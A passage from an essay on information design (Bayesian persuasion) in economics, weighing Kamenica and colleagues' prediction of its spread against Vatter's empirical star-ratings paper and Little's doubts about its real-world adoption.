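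Two years before Little's article, Kamenica and colleagues predicted that information design would become "a routine tool of an economist in the near future". They compared it with mechanism design, the theory of how to choose the rules of auctions and contracts, which took forty years to become ubiquitous in economic models. So far the prediction has been more accurate for theorists than for economists who work with data. Inostroza and Pavan's work on stress tests and Basak and Zhou's work on alerts, for example, apply the theory to policy questions without estimating anything.

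Vatter's paper is the clearest answer to Little's doubts because it uses real data to reach the practical conclusion that choosing the right weights and pass mark matters more than adding grades. This supports using information design as a tool for regulators. However, Little questioned whether politicians, prosecutors or companies persuade by committing themselves to signals, and the paper offers no evidence that they do.

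There is even less evidence that institutions have adopted the theory. A May 2022 *New York Times* opinion piece, quoted by Little, said that "Bayesian persuasion hasn't been widely embraced by policymakers". A year later, Vatter's policy brief still presented the new star ratings as a proposal.
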